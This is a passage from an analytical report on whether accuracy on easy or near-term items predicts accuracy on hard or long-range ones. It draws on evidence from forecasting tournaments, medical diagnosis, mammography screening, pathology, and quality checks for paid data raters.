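This is good evidence that forecasting skill lasts. But the later questions were of the same kind as the earlier ones and also resolved within months, so it doesn't show that the skill extends to more distant events.

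### A one-hour test

An employer who needs forecasters now can't wait for 100 questions to resolve. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy across a wide variety of events, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87 between test scores and accuracy. Like the percentages above, the 75% refers to differences between people.

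The test combines thinking tasks with real forecasting questions. One task measures denominator neglect, the tendency to think that 9 in 100 is a better chance than 1 in 10 because 9 is the larger number. In another, people revise a probability after seeing new evidence. Skills like these predicted accuracy even after the researchers accounted for general intelligence. The forecasting questions cover figures such as the annual change in US food prices in a given month. People answer with several values from low to high to show how uncertain they are.

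An employer can score the thinking tasks immediately but has to wait a month or more for the answers to the forecasting questions. *Telling the Future* describes an earlier version of the test that explained more than 60% of the variance as a whole, but only about 40% with the thinking tasks alone. The thinking tasks, which take up most of the hour-long test, may therefore give an employer a useful score at once, though one with less predictive power than the full test.

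Merkle and colleagues report on two samples from the same project. In a pilot, 170 people recruited through Facebook forecast 15 economic, political and entertainment figures. In the main study, 1,194 people forecast 36. A combined score on the thinking tasks correlated with forecasting error at −0.71 in the pilot and about −0.67 in the main study, accounting for 50% and 45% of the variance. The full set of tasks took about 103 minutes in the pilot, but a 17-minute selection still correlated with error at −0.61.

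These are strong correlations between short tasks with known answers and judgments about an uncertain future. They may be weaker among applicants who are already good at reasoning, because of range restriction. Like the easy items in the three-ability example, the tasks were also more informative about weak forecasters than strong ones. In the study that reported the 75% figure, two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a pass mark there would have rejected about a third of them, even though they had already proved themselves in tournaments.

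### Chance and distance

A forecasting question can be hard because the outcome depends on chance. Nobody can beat an average Brier score of 0.25 when predicting a fair coin, so skilled and unskilled people who all answer 50% will get the same score. This kind of difficulty doesn't require more ability, and it makes the answers less useful for measuring ability.

In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues try to separate chance from difficulty in the 1,194 people's forecasts. Their model divides the typical spread of errors on a question by exp(aθ), where θ is the forecaster's ability and a is the question's discrimination. If a is 1, someone one standard deviation above average in ability has errors spread 37% as widely as an average forecaster's. A second term shifts everyone's forecasts away from the outcome by the same amount. If oil prices jump without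 warning, good forecasters may agree closely and all be wrong. The model gives the highest ability to people whose forecasts match the expected forecast for each question, even if the outcome is a surprise. That is sensible when surprises are pure chance, but it would underrate someone who correctly predicted the surprise.

Distant events are harder to forecast because more can happen in 25 years than in five, and current information becomes less useful. Even so, Lunsford and West (2026) found in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* that simple statistical models gave reasonably well-calibrated forecasts of economic figures 10 and 25 years ahead. A forecast can be well calibrated without being precise, however, if it gives a suitably wide range.

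Researchers can now also score some forecasts made 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, went back to predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups judged whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also judged whether certain borders would change.

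| Subject | Specialists' average Brier score | Other forecasters' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons, but the small difference on borders was not statistically significant. As questions reached further into the future, errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. This suggests that some kinds of knowledge remain useful for decades, and that accuracy declines more slowly on topics where specialists have such knowledge.

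The study is weaker evidence about forecasting records because it compared specialists with other people, rather than people who had forecast well with people who had forecast badly. The three time spans also overlap. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 settled the 5-, 10- and 25-year questions asked in 1997, so anyone who expected the tests gained on all three. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status over the whole period, and the researchers had chosen subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

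Long-range questions also require forecasters to compound yearly risks, which hardly matters over a few months. A constant 1% chance of nuclear war each year becomes 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a century. Most of the forecasters in the study who saw some risk in the first five years raised their estimates for longer periods by less than a constant yearly risk would imply. A good record on short questions doesn't show that someone can avoid this mistake.

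### When the world is changing

A question can also be hard because a pattern that used to hold is breaking down. A habit that earned someone a good record might then make their forecasts worse. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament may be an example. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to discuss threats to humanity and predict how likely they were. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

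The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
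| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time.

Four results are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because faster progress in AI would raise all of them. The Olympiad result is also a biased choice. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) points out that events that happen soon after a forecast are mostly ones that happened sooner than expected. If no AI system had yet reached gold-medal level, the question of when one would reach it would still be open, and the superforecasters' caution wouldn't count in their favour. Without the Olympiad result,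 the averages are 12.2% and 30.0%, so the superforecasters still look worse.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on green technology, though both groups expected it to advance faster than it did. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

One explanation for both results is that superforecasters expect less change. This habit usually makes forecasts more accurate. In the same tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. But the habit would lead to errors in a field that is changing quickly, and those errors wouldn't show up in a record from subjects that change slowly.

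In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked 28 AI language models to forecast quantities such as territory and population in simulated strategy games. Models with better results on general benchmarks made better forecasts for the nearest dates (rank correlation 0.67) but worse forecasts for the farthest dates (−0.42). The stronger models detected accelerating growth sooner and projected it further ahead, so their highest estimates were much too high when the growth ended.

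To find the cause, the researchers simulated epidemics that grew faster and faster until a public-health measure ended them. The stronger models again did worse (correlation −0.62). They did better (0.61) when growth was steady before a similar drop, so a sudden drop was not enough to cause the reversal. In real measles data from 1928 to 1962, the correlation also fell from 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.42 for forecasts 16 weeks ahead. The experiments show that forecasters who are more accurate at short range can be less accurate at longer range, even on the same subject, though these were AI models and people may behave differently.

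The reversal in the strategy games did not show up in Brier scores on yes-or-no questions, where the stronger models still looked better, with a correlation of 0.45. Suppose two forecasters are both 90% sure that there will be more than 1,000 cases, but one expects 2,000 and the other 2 million. If there turn out to be 500, both get a Brier score of 0.81. Only a score that accounts for the size of the error will show that the second forecast was far worse.

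### Why a zero correlation doesn't settle the matter

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also forecast risks by 2100. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on these risks. This doesn't show whether short-run skill carries over to distant questions, because the questions about 2100 have no answers yet and nobody can measure accuracy on them.

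Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 10%. All the skilled forecasters say 10%, while half of the unskilled ones say 1% and the other half say 19%. Both groups average 10%, so the correlation between skill and belief is zero, even though the skilled forecasters are exactly right and the unskilled ones are all 9 percentage points off. The correlation therefore misses that skill on checkable questions perfectly predicts accuracy on this one.

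A strong correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term estimates wouldn't have proved that good judgment carries over to distant questions either. If the most accurate forecasters had all given low estimates, they might have had better judgment, or they might have shared a habit of expecting little change, which could work over three years but fail over eighty.

The tournament was also poorly suited to detecting a correlation. Luck has a large effect on a score from 38 questions, especially if several depend on the same trend. The participants were also probably much more alike in skill than the general public. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, whereas the most and least accurate groups within the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Noisy scores and the narrow range of skill could therefore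 have hidden a modest relationship.

The result does show that, for now, knowing who was accurate doesn't help anyone choose between high and low estimates of these risks. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts about computers that might have subjective experiences, found something similar. It measured accuracy on just two questions, which asked participants to predict other participants' answers. Of about 50 correlations between this accuracy and people's other answers, four were statistically significant, and two or three would be expected by chance alone. The more accurate participants tended to expect digital minds to multiply faster once they existed, but again nobody can yet check whether they are right.

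Tetlock and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with nuclear war. In 1997, specialists in nuclear proliferation put the chance of one within 25 years at 11% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same estimates for the next century, 40% and 42%, so trusting the specialists more would hardly change the forecast. And if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score for the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. With events this rare, even 25 years of results can't show who understood the risk better.

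Questions a few years ahead offer a more practical test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but describes how to extend such records to long-range questions as an open problem. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The institute can then compare people's accuracy on the first 38 questions with their accuracy on forecasts made eight years ahead.

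## Does a doctor's accuracy on routine cases predict accuracy on difficult ones?

A biopsy or a year or two of follow-up can often settle a difficult diagnosis, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. Doctors are much less accurate on difficult cases than on routine ones, but it is less clear whether the doctors who do best on routine cases also do best on difficult ones. Getting one case right is only weak evidence that a doctor will get the next one right, and radiologists' scores on test sets correlate weakly to moderately with their results in practice.

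### From 55% to 6%

Meyer and colleagues (2013) asked 118 general internists in the United States to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received each case in four stages, from the patient's history to the results of a definitive test. At each stage they gave up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests, which could make them less likely to discover a mistake.

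Accuracy on the easier cases would therefore have been a very poor forecast of accuracy on the harder ones. But the experiment can't show whether the same doctors did best on both. If every doctor attempted both harder cases, 5.8% is about 14 correct diagnoses out of 236, so at least 104 of the 118 doctors got both wrong. Even if the 14 correct answers came from 14 different doctors who had all got both easier cases right, the correlation between the two scores would be only about 0.47, assuming success on one easier case was independent of success on the other.

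A test with more cases can still fail to show whether some doctors are more accurate than others. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, gave 12 fairly difficult cases to 69 first-year trainees in general practice. The trainees' scores averaged 42%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If every trainee had had the same 42% chance on every case, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 14 points. The scores therefore give no clear sign that some trainees were better than others. Luck produces less variation when some cases are much harder than others, so some real differences could still be hidden. The trainees were also at the same stage of the same programme, so they may have differed less than doctors in general.

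The trainees were slightly more confident in their correct diagnoses (6.2 out of 9 on average) than in their incorrect ones (5.2). Half of them learned the right answer after each case, but this didn't bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

Experience doesn't always improve accuracy much. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), doctors tried to identify melanomas on the face from images. Those with one to four years' experience were right 49.9% of the time when they had to distinguish among many kinds of lesion, and 71.5% of the time when they only had to tell melanoma from benign lesions. Those with more than eight years' experience were right 49.1% and 71.1% of the time. Part of the higher accuracy on the simpler task must come from guessing, which is more often right when there are fewer options.

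Ilgen, Bowen and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing diagnostic performance and the utility of clinical vignette-based assessment*, tested 393 medical students, trainees and faculty members on written cases of differing complexity. Both complexity and experience affected accuracy. Participants who gave their first impression were about as accurate as those who followed a directed search for the diagnosis. Chess players, by contrast, did better when they thought beyond their first idea.

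### Why one case predicts so little about the next

In the 1970s, researchers watched doctors and students question simulated patients while thinking aloud, hoping to find the reasoning process that made experts better. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* explains that students used the same process as experts, forming a few hypotheses early and then testing them, but that experts' hypotheses were better. The researchers also found that a person's performance on one case did not predict their performance on another. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka set out this finding in 1978, and it became known as case specificity.

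Later studies usually found a weak relationship rather than none. *Effectiveness of SNAPPS for improving clinical reasoning in postgraduates* gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between scores on different cases. In *Multiple tutorial-based assessments*, lasting differences between medical students accounted for only 10% of the variation in first-year tutorial scores, while 36% came from students doing better in some course units than in others. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.11 between single scores from two different units, near the low end of the typical range.

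If r is the average correlation between two cases, a test of k cases has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the standard formula for lengthening a test, which we used earlier for Myers's aptitude items. A reliability of 0.8 is a common target for scores that affect individuals.

| Correlation between two cases | Reliability of 2 cases | Reliability of 12 cases | Cases needed for 0.8 |
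|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 10 |

Real examinations have often had a reliability below 0.8. Turnbull, Danoff and Norman (1996) studied one with morning and afternoon sessions. The examiners agreed with each other reasonably well, but agreement between a candidate's results in the two sessions was only 0.30 to 0.47, and the whole examination had a reliability of 0.57 to 0.69. Reducing the scores to pass, borderline or fail lowered reliability further.

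Even with case specificity, routine cases could be a good guide to difficult ones. Suppose doctors' scores on any two cases correlate at 0.2, whatever the difficulty. Their scores on 20 routine cases would then correlate at 0.83 with their scores on 20 difficult ones, because luck on individual cases would largely average out. But if scores on a routine case and a difficult one correlate at only 0.1, while scores on two cases of similar difficulty still correlate at 0.2, the correlation between the two 20-case scores drops to 0.42. The typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between cases doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because it covers pairs of cases regardless of difficulty.

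### Narrow knowledge or luck?

One explanation for case specificity is that diagnosis depends on knowledge of particular diseases. A doctor who knows a lot about heart failure may know little about skin disease. If so, doctors should at least be consistent within a subject.

Accuracy on one medical question often doesn't predict accuracy on another, even within the same case. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, analysed three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students, in which each case could have several questions. About 80% of the error in the scores came from students doing better on some questions than on others within the same case. Differences between cases contributed much less. Researchers who tested people on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) found that performance varied mainly between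 examples of the same heart problem, rather than between different problems. *Clinical Reasoning* (2016) also reports little consistency between cases that share a diagnosis.

These results suggest that broad gaps in knowledge are not the main cause, but they don't show that the rest is luck. Two questions about one patient may require different facts, and a student may know one but not the other. To separate luck from these narrow gaps in knowledge, examiners would have to ask the same question twice, far enough apart for students to forget their first answer.

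Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical competence*, took a third view. They studied medical students' final scores in hospital placements and concluded that students needed both specific knowledge and a problem-solving ability that did not depend on the subject. They attributed case specificity to students' experience and the difficulty of the cases as well as to knowledge.

Which explanation is right matters to test designers because, as with the database questions earlier, a longer test reduces the effect of luck but can't make up for testing the wrong knowledge. An examiner who tested a doctor on fifty routine chest infections would learn little about whether the doctor can recognise a rare disease of the pancreas.

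### Test sets and real mammograms

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer often take tests made up of old mammograms, and researchers can compare the results with the radiologists' everyday work. For each mammogram, a radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further checks. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist does not recall.

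Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) compared 83 US radiologists' performance on test mammograms with their performance in everyday screening, in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*. Only about 0.5% of the everyday screenings measured involved cancer, compared with 14% or 28% of the test mammograms. They also describe smaller studies by Rutter and Taplin (2000) and by Soh and colleagues (2015). Scott (2009) studied PERFORMS, a British national scheme in which people who read screening mammograms assess themselves on challenging cases, in *The relationship between real life breast screening and an annual self assessment*.

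| Study | Readers | Correlations between test and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Rutter and Taplin | 27 | 0.41 for specificity, about 0.18 for sensitivity |
| Scott | 39 | 0.29 to 0.41 for several measures |
| Soh and colleagues (2015) | 20 | 0.30 to 0.57 for several measures, none for test specificity |
| Miglioretti and colleagues | 83 | 0.15 for sensitivity, 0.14 for specificity |

Miglioretti and colleagues give Rutter and Taplin's figure for sensitivity as −0.18, but the minus sign appears to be a mistake, because the midpoint of the plausible range they give (−0.27 to 0.59) is 0.16.

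The studies disagree about which measures carry over, perhaps because luck affects the measures so much. In Rutter and Taplin's data, the 27 radiologists' sensitivities on 30 test cancers had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and luck alone could have produced up to 7. Specificity had a standard deviation of 6 points, compared with about 4 from luck, so it did reflect lasting differences between radiologists. Luck also affected the everyday figures, since the average radiologist had seen only 15 women with cancer over the whole period.

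But a lasting difference in specificity can reflect how readily radiologists recall women rather than how skilled they are. A radiologist who recalls women readily will have low specificity both on a test and at work, even if they distinguish cancer from healthy tissue as well as anyone else. When Rutter and Taplin separated the tendency to recall from the ability to distinguish cancer from healthy tissue, the correlation for ability was −0.03, with a plausible range of −0.48 to 0.45. That range is too wide to rule out a useful relationship in ability, but the 0.41 correlation for specificity is not good evidence of one.

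Miglioretti and colleagues also compared easier tests with harder ones. In the easier sets, experts considered 13% of the cancers subtle and 33% obvious. In the harder sets, they considered 33% subtle and 20% obvious. On the easier sets, the correlation between test and practice was 0.04 for sensitivity and −0.05 for specificity. On the harder sets, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.26. They were highest, at 0.37 and 0.28, on the harder sets that also contained fewer cancers. Miglioretti and colleagues suggest that obvious cancers don't help distinguish radiologists because most radiologists find them easily. This fits the earlier calculation, in which easy items provided little information about good raters.

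The evidence for harder tests is weak, however. The plausible ranges for the easier and harder sets overlap, and results from individual sets were erratic. The correlation between sensitivity on the test and in practice was 0.38 for one of the easier sets but −0.51 for the harder set with the same number of cancers. The gap between the specificity correlations, −0.05 and 0.26, may be due to chance or to differences between the groups of radiologists. Specificity depends only on the mammograms without cancer, and most of these were the same in the easier and harder sets, so making the cancers subtler shouldn't have changed the correlation much.

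Larger studies of PERFORMS have found a relationship between test scores and performance in practice, but not necessarily a strong one. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?*, sorted 447 readers into four groups by how many cancers they found and how many women they recalled in practice. The groups' test scores differed significantly, but the published statistics imply that a reader's group accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.19. PERFORMS is now compulsory for screening readers in the UK. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, write that recent work shows it accurately reflects real-life performance, but the 2019 result supports only a weaker claim.

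Test scores may be more useful for predicting who will improve. In *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (2024), 41 readers' sensitivity on a test correlated at 0.69 with the change in their cancer detection rates in practice around the year of their first test. Specificity correlated at −0.53 with that change, so readers whose detection rates rose most also tended to recall more healthy women on the test. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect a greater willingness to recall.

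Readers also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, asked ten expert readers to each reread about 200 mammograms they had already judged in practice. Agreement between the old and new judgments, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.69 to 0.73. For two readings, a W of 0.5 means no correlation, so these figures correspond to rank correlations of only about 0.38 to 0.46. Another five experts read one test set twice under identical conditions and reached a W of 0.77, or a correlation of about 0.54. Most of the disagreement between test and practice could therefore come from readers varying between readings rather than from differences between tests and real work.

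The setting can still affect how accurate people are. Miglioretti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers mixed 100 cancers into the ordinary work of six radiologists, where about 1% of cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the 100 cancers during ordinary work, but only 12% of the same cancers on a test in which half the cases were cancers. The rarity of cancer in ordinary work seems a likely cause of the difference, although the two settings also differed in other ways. Hidden gold items therefore have an advantage over an entrance test, because raters see them during ordinary work.

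### Where pathologists disagree

When a radiologist finds something suspicious, a pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope. Elmore and colleagues (2015) had 115 US pathologists each diagnose 60 breast biopsies from a collection of 240, then compared their answers with diagnoses that a panel of three experts had agreed on.

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | Panel members' own first answers that agreed |
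|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 97% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% | 80% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |

A test made up only of invasive cancers would show almost nothing of the trouble pathologists have with atypia. Each pathologist saw about six invasive cancers, and if everyone had a 96% chance of diagnosing each one correctly, nearly four in five would get all six right. Accuracy varied much less between pathologists than between diagnoses. Pathologists who saw at least 20 breast cases a week agreed with the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw fewer than five.

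Atypia is hard to diagnose partly because it lies in the middle of the scale, so pathologists can err in either direction. In atypia cases, they gave a less serious diagnosis than the panel 35% of the time and a more serious one 17% of the time. The panel may not always have been right. Its members initially disagreed on a quarter of all the biopsies, and Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' do.

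Unlike Meyer's internists, the pathologists had a useful sense of which cases were difficult. They wanted a second opinion on 36% of their diagnoses, and agreed with the panel on 63% of those, compared with 82% of the rest. An employer could use such requests to decide which judgments someone else should check.

The most direct evidence would be a correlation between individual clinicians' scores on easy and hard cases, but none of the results described here includes one. Elmore's data could provide it, because each pathologist diagnosed about 18 cases of atypia and 42 others. The differences between pathologists on atypia also seem to be real. The published margin of error implies that their agreement rates had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, whereas chance alone would produce about 12.

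But a simple correlation between accuracy on easy and hard slides could mislead. A pathologist who readily diagnoses atypia will agree with the panel more often on atypia but less often on benign tissue, so accuracy on the two could be negatively correlated even if skill is not. Researchers would need to separate this tendency from the ability to tell the diagnoses apart, as with the radiologists' tendency to recall patients.

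## What do easy test items reveal about paid raters?

Paid raters often have less training than doctors and less reason to care about each answer, so a rater who gets an easy item wrong may not have been trying. Experiments partly support this, because raters who miss easy items also do worse on other clear ones. But raters who pass may still lack the skill for hard items. Easy items are also becoming less useful for catching carelessness, because a careless rater can now ask a chatbot.

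### If effort is all that differs

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a rater who judges each item carefully with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. (Here θ stands for effort, not ability as it did in IRT.) This is a mixture model, because a rater's answers are a mixture of careful judgments and coin tosses. If q is the chance that a careful rater picks the better of two answers, a rater's accuracy is

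θq + (1 − θ)/2 = ½ + θ(q − ½)

On an easy item, q, the chance that a careful answer is right, is close to 1. If careless answers are right half the time, a rater who gets 90% of easy items right is being careful about 80% of the time. On hard items with a q of 0.6, that rater will be right about 58% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who is always careful.

Since q is the same for everyone, raters differ only in effort. With enough items, ranking raters by their easy scores would also rank them correctly on hard items, but a ten-point difference on the easy items would mean only a two-point difference on the hard ones. If an item misleads most careful people, so that q is below one half, raters who try harder do worse on it. The model fits the inattentive specialist described at the start, but it cannot represent the conscientious novice who gets everyday questions right and technical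 ones wrong.

Liu and colleagues also analyzed raters who know about the checks and earn a bonus for passing. A rater who is almost sure of the bonus can save effort until passing is in doubt again, so adding gold items makes the result less predictable than it would be if effort were fixed. Even under the best payment scheme, the variance of the result may fall only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 10 items to 40 would then cut the variance by about 60%, whereas with fixed effort it would nearly eliminate it.

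An earlier paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), found that comparing a rater's two answers to the same question often gave better estimates of effort than comparing the rater's answers with an expert's, especially on questions that divide careful people evenly. On such a question, a careful rater will agree with an expert half the time, which is no better than guessing, but should usually give the same answer twice. An employer can therefore check effort on hard items without knowing the answers.

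### Ninety raters and two gold items

Liu and colleagues tested gold items on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person saw nine risky requests and chose the safer of two AI answers to each. Two of the nine were gold items, and people who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic pay.

For half the raters, the gold items were the two on which a reward model was most certain. (A reward model is a program trained on people's judgments to score AI answers.) The other half saw the same two items with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. The table shows accuracy on the seven remaining items.

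| Gold items | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for certainty | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 |
| Answer dictated | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 |

Both kinds of gold item identified raters who did better on the remaining items. Liu and colleagues conclude that the items chosen for certainty did this more effectively, but the evidence is weak. With 45 raters in each group and seven items each, the four-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of about five points. One of the dictated items was also flawed. As published, it told raters to select the more harmful answer, so anyone who followed the general instruction to choose the safer one would have failed it.

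The experiment gives little evidence about hard items, because the other seven items were nearly as clear as the gold ones. The researchers kept only pairs for which a reward model gave at least a 90% chance to the answer that people had originally preferred, and they did not split the results by difficulty. If we treat the seven as perfectly easy, the mixture model implies that raters who passed the gold items chosen for certainty were careful about 84% of the time, while those who failed them were careful about 62% of the time. On hard items with a q of 0.6, the 11-point accuracy gap between the two groups would shrink to about two points. This forecast assumes that the raters differed only in effort.

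The mixture model also assumes that a rater is equally careful with every item. Liu and colleagues recommend that gold items have certain answers and follow the same distribution as the rest of the work, but choosing the items with the most certain answers makes the gold items easier than the rest. This doesn't matter in the model, but real raters may well read a short reply properly and skim a long technical one.

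### When trying isn't enough

In other models, a diligent rater can still fail. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gave each rater an ability, α, and each image a difficulty, 1/β. The chance of a correct label is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

As an image gets harder, β approaches 0 and every rater's accuracy approaches 50%, sooner for raters with low ability. A rater whose ability (α) is below 0 tends to give the wrong answer, perhaps because they misunderstood the instructions.

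Liu and colleagues offer an alternative to their mixture model that keeps the same formula but replaces β with the difference in quality between two answers and α with the rater's effort. Labels alone therefore can't show whether α measures skill or effort. An employer might find out by paying more for accuracy, which should change effort sooner than skill.

The mixture model is easier to tell apart from an ability model. The next table compares two pairs of raters. The raters in the first pair differ only in how often they are careful, and those in the second differ only in ability. For the second pair, β is 3 on easy items, 1 on medium items and 0.4 on hard ones.

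| Items | Careful 100% v 80% of the time | Ability of 2 v 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.0% v 89.2% (gap 9.8) | 99.8% v 95.3% (gap 4.5) |
| Medium | 80.0% v 74.0% (gap 6.0) | 88.1% v 73.1% (gap 15.0) |
| Hard | 60.0% v 58.0% (gap 2.0) | 69.0% v 59.9% (gap 9.1) |

The accuracy gap between raters is widest on easy items if some of them guess more often, but wider on medium and hard items if they differ in ability. In the chess data, the gap between amateurs and tournament players widened as positions became more dangerous, so blind guessing can't explain it. Liu and colleagues could have run the same check on their raters if they had included harder items.

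However, a widening gap would not prove that ability is responsible, because some careless raters skim instead of guessing at random. A rater who skims will get most easy items right and many hard ones wrong, just like a careful rater with little skill. Easy gold items therefore catch people who aren't reading at all but may miss people who read too quickly.

Whitehill and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which all raters labelled every easy image correctly, but good raters got 95% of hard images right and bad ones 54%. No test made of easy images could have told them apart. The paper gives the ratio of good raters to bad as 25 to 1, but this appears to be reversed. A majority vote would be wrong on about 10% of images if only two of the 50 raters were good, close to the 11.2% that the paper reports, but it would almost never be wrong if 48 were good. Whitehill and colleagues reduced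 the error rate to 4.5% by estimating rater ability and image difficulty together from the labels, without any gold items.

They also asked 20 online workers to pick out enjoyment smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes, in 160 images of smiling faces. The majority vote matched two trained experts on 72% of the images, and the researchers' method matched them on 78%. Answering "no" every time would have matched them on 64%. The task is hard even for certified experts, so lack of skill probably explains many of the workers' mistakes.

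### Agreement without accuracy

In *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Zhang, Mille and colleagues put 200 people through a staged test to find reliable raters of AI-written summaries. They recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only experienced workers with an approval rate of at least 99%. After training, the workers rated summaries of three documents on qualities such as grammar and faithfulness to the original. The last document contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

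Sixty-two people failed to follow that instruction. Of the 138 who followed it, only 26 made no more than one mistake, judged against the researchers' own ratings. Many people who passed the attention check still failed the test of judgment, although some may have noticed the highlighted text and skimmed the rest.

The 26 could then do about an hour of further rating, and 12 finished it. One of the 12 submitted most of their ratings in less time than people usually need to read the article. That worker had passed the qualification test, so passing did not guarantee effort later.

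Eight of the 12 then completed a longer job, judging how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Agreement among them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who had not been through the selection process. But on a sample of 50 questions, the rank correlation between the selected workers' median ratings and experts' ratings was only 0.03.

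The plausible range for that correlation runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the selected workers might have matched the experts fairly well or tended to contradict them. The experts were also an uncertain standard, since the alpha for agreement among them was 0.52. Still, GPT-4's ratings of the same sample had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so the experts' ratings followed some pattern that another judge could match. The study shows that staged testing can find raters who agree with one another, but it doesn't show that those raters are right.

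### From practice essays to later ones

Essay marking provides better evidence that raters' test scores predict their accuracy on later work. Before scoring essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, raters take a calibration test of essays with known correct scores. Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, asked 45 raters to score 75 calibration essays and then another 100 on the same essay question. Raters who were more accurate on the first set tended to be more accurate on the second.

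Longer calibration tests predicted later accuracy better, but even a ten-essay test correlated reasonably well with it. Pass-or-fail decisions based on ten essays matched those based on all 75 in 87% of cases. How impressive that is depends on how many raters passed. If 80% passed the long test, for example, admitting everyone would have matched its decisions 80% of the time. Failing raters for any badly wrong score improved the correlation with later accuracy but made decisions from short tests much less reliable.

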